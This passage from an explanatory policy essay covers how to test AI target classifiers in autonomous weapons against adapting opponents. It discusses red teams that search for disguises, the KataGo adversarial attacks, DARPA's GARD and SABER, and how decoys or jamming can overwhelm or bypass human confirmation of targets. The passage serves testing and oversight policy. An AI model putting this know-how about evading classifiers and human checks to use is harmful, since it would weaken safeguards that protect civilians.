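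An opponent can also change its paint faster than the Coons–Reed bill would require a new verification. Each verification would be valid for three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", but the variant rule does not mention enemy countermeasures. In Ukraine, photographs of two different paint patterns appeared within three days. The bill would still require testing later software changes and monitoring the operational environment for changes, so the three-year period is not the only safeguard.

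The bill also has a gap in air defence. Its testing duty exempts supervised weapons that intercept saturation attacks, although the directive's testing rules cover them. Yet decoys such as the foam Gerbera are meant to exhaust these weapons.

Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026. It still had to negotiate and pass the final defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

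### What a test without failures can prove

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and lower when p is higher. If a weapon passes all 300, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

The same number of trials can support much weaker claims, depending on how the testers ran them.

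| Result of the trials | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures in 300 independent trials | below 1% |
| One failure in 300 independent trials | below 1.6% |
| No failures in 3,000 independent trials | below 0.1% |
| No failures in 300 trials, held on ten days whose weather decides every result that day | below 26% |
| No failures in 30 trials of each of ten disguises, if the opponent always uses the worst one | below 9.5% |

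In the fourth row, the testers have made only ten independent observations. The last row matters most for an adapting opponent. If the ten disguises were equally common, 300 trials without a failure would still support an average failure rate below 1%. But an opponent that finds the disguise the classifier handles worst will use it every time, and the testers tried it only 30 times. They have learned nothing about disguises that weren't on their list.

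After its first patch, the Go program KataGo won 1,000 games in a row against the attacker it had been losing to. That record implied a failure rate below 0.3%, yet the next attacker won almost every game. The measurement was accurate, but it covered only KataGo's performance against one opponent that had stopped learning.

### Testing against a red team that learns

In a better test, a red team, a group that plays the enemy, searches for disguises. The testers allow the team a fixed number of probes, then measure the classifier on the best disguise the team has found. Let H(n) be the hit rate after n probes and F(n) the false alarm rate at the threshold the operator would then use. The usual laboratory scores are H(0) and F(0). The test should include the false alarm rate because an operator can restore the hit rate by lowering the threshold, but the classifier will then mistake more civilians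 for targets.

The invented figures below compare an old classifier with a refined one, both set to a false alarm rate of 2%.

| Probes allowed | Hit rate of old classifier | Hit rate of refined classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 62% | 75% |
| 20 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 35% |

The refined classifier is 20 points better in the laboratory and still clearly better after five probes, but worse after 20 probes. Whether to field it depends on how many informative probes the opponent can make before the next retraining. An opponent that loses a crewed truck with each failed attempt may never make 20, while one that uses dummies might make them in a week.

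A red team can attack both the old classifier and the new one in this way, so testers can make a comparison that is not possible in war. They have to repeat the test after every retraining, since a new version may perform better than the old one before any probes but worse after 20.

Comparing two classifiers this way takes many passes. Suppose five red teams each make 20 probes, and the testers then run 100 passes with each team's best disguise, enough to measure the hit rate to within about ten percentage points. That takes 600 passes for one classifier and 1,200 for two. At 50 passes a day, the comparison would last 24 days, longer than the three weeks that the refined classifier stayed ahead in the repainting example. Testers would have to use recorded or simulated footage for most of the work and keep live vehicles for the most promising disguises. They would still need some live tests,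 because a simulation cannot reveal a weakness that its designers left out.

A red team's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Several attackers trained against KataGo stalled before later ones succeeded. The result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the classifier, as it did in RAND's image tests. A red team's score therefore means little unless the testers report what the team knew, what materials it had and whether it included soldiers as well as engineers.

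In 2023, a National Academies committee reported in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* that the US Air Force was only beginning to adopt modern AI and had no settled way of testing it. The committee recommended putting a senior officer or civilian official in charge of the effort.

DARPA has sponsored two programmes on the problem. The first, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), sought defences against broad classes of attack and ways to measure how well those defences work. Its researchers released Armory, a software platform for running attacks on a model under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Engineers can easily rerun such tests after each retraining. But a fixed collection of attacks, like the 300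 trials, shows only how a classifier handles patterns that somebody has already made.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is closer to the test described above. It aims to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air systems under operational conditions. DARPA is unlikely to publish what the team finds about particular weapons, since an opponent could use the results to find weaknesses.

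### Depending less on one classifier

Even a good testing programme will miss some disguises, so an operator also needs to limit the damage when the classifier fails, for example by adding a second sensor. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each flag 80% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, and their errors are independent. The opponent finds a paint pattern that lowers the camera's hit rate to 20% but does not affect the heat sensor.

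| Rule for flagging a vehicle | Hit rate before painting | Hit rate after painting | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Either sensor flags it | 96% | 84% | 9.8% |
| Both sensors flag it | 64% | 16% | 0.25% |

If the weapon acts when either sensor detects a target, the paint becomes nearly useless, but false alarms almost double. Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians far better, but a disguise that fools one sensor is then enough to defeat the system. A second sensor also adds weight and cost to every drone. With a weapon that destroys itself, like the $6,000 Hornet, the operator has to buy another sensor for each strike.

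Using several different models with one camera avoids the extra hardware. The opponent has to find a disguise that fools them all, or guess which model is running. However, each model needs its own training and testing, and models trained on the same images may share the same weaknesses. Training each model on different images may not fix this, since it made RAND's classifiers easier to fool.

The operator can also restrict where and when a weapon may attack. The directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Such limits help most when they exclude civilian traffic. If a classifier flags 80% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian on a road with 950 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones. On a track with 50 of each, about 6% of the flagged vehicles are civilian.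 But the opponent can learn the limits from where its trucks are hit, and then drive elsewhere or at another hour.

Another option is to have the classifier abstain when an object looks unlike its training examples. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot engage as its commanders intended must break off or ask a person for further input. Abstaining prevents a confident wrong label on an unusual civilian vehicle, but it may also protect an opponent's striped trucks. If the weapon breaks off, every truck that looks strange enough gets through. If it asks for help, the opponent can present enough strange objects to overwhelm the people who answer. The check for unfamiliarity is also a classifier, with its own threshold and errors, so the red team should attack it too.

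### Should a person confirm each target?

Under the directive, a weapon that has the necessary approvals may select and engage targets without anyone confirming each one. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security. A Pentagon official described a stricter practice to NOTUS, saying that "a human is always in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

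The argument for having a person confirm targets is that people and software make different mistakes. Zebra stripes may confuse a classifier, but anyone watching the video will see a striped truck. An opponent must therefore find a disguise that fools both, and it cannot compute one against a human analyst as it can against a copy of the classifier. A person can also use information that is not in the image, such as where the vehicle came from or whether a refugee convoy is due on the road.

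Human confirmation catches few of the targets a classifier misses unless some analysts also watch footage it has not flagged. Confirmation also takes time and usually requires a working radio link. One source gave 20 seconds as the time per check for the Israeli tool Lavender. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 330 metres. At the same rate, if 100 drones arrive within ten minutes, at least four people have to check them without a pause. An opponent can lengthen the delay with decoys, or jam the link so that requests for confirmation never reach anyone.

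A person can instead approve the target before launch, but the opponent may change before the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If it may, the software decides which tanks belonged to the formation, and the opponent has avoided most of the human check by dispersing.

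Mannequins, military vans that look civilian, and bad records can fool people too. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. If a person was in the loop, as the Pentagon says is always the case, that person approved the strike without correcting the error. When nearly all of the software's suggestions are right, someone who approves everything will seldom be wrong and will get little practice at catching the exceptions.

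A red team should therefore test the software and the people together, at the pace and with the number of screens they would have in war. It should also test the weapon without people if it can operate alone. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. A military that relies on such a rule can drop it when jamming or losses increase, and results from tests that included a person would then no longer apply.

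The acceptable delay depends on the harm a false alarm would cause. A cheap interceptor that hits an unmanned decoy wastes a few thousand dollars, so waiting for a person to check the target is hard to justify when armed drones are close. On a road shared with civilians, a false alarm can kill a family, so letting some trucks escape during the check is often the smaller loss.
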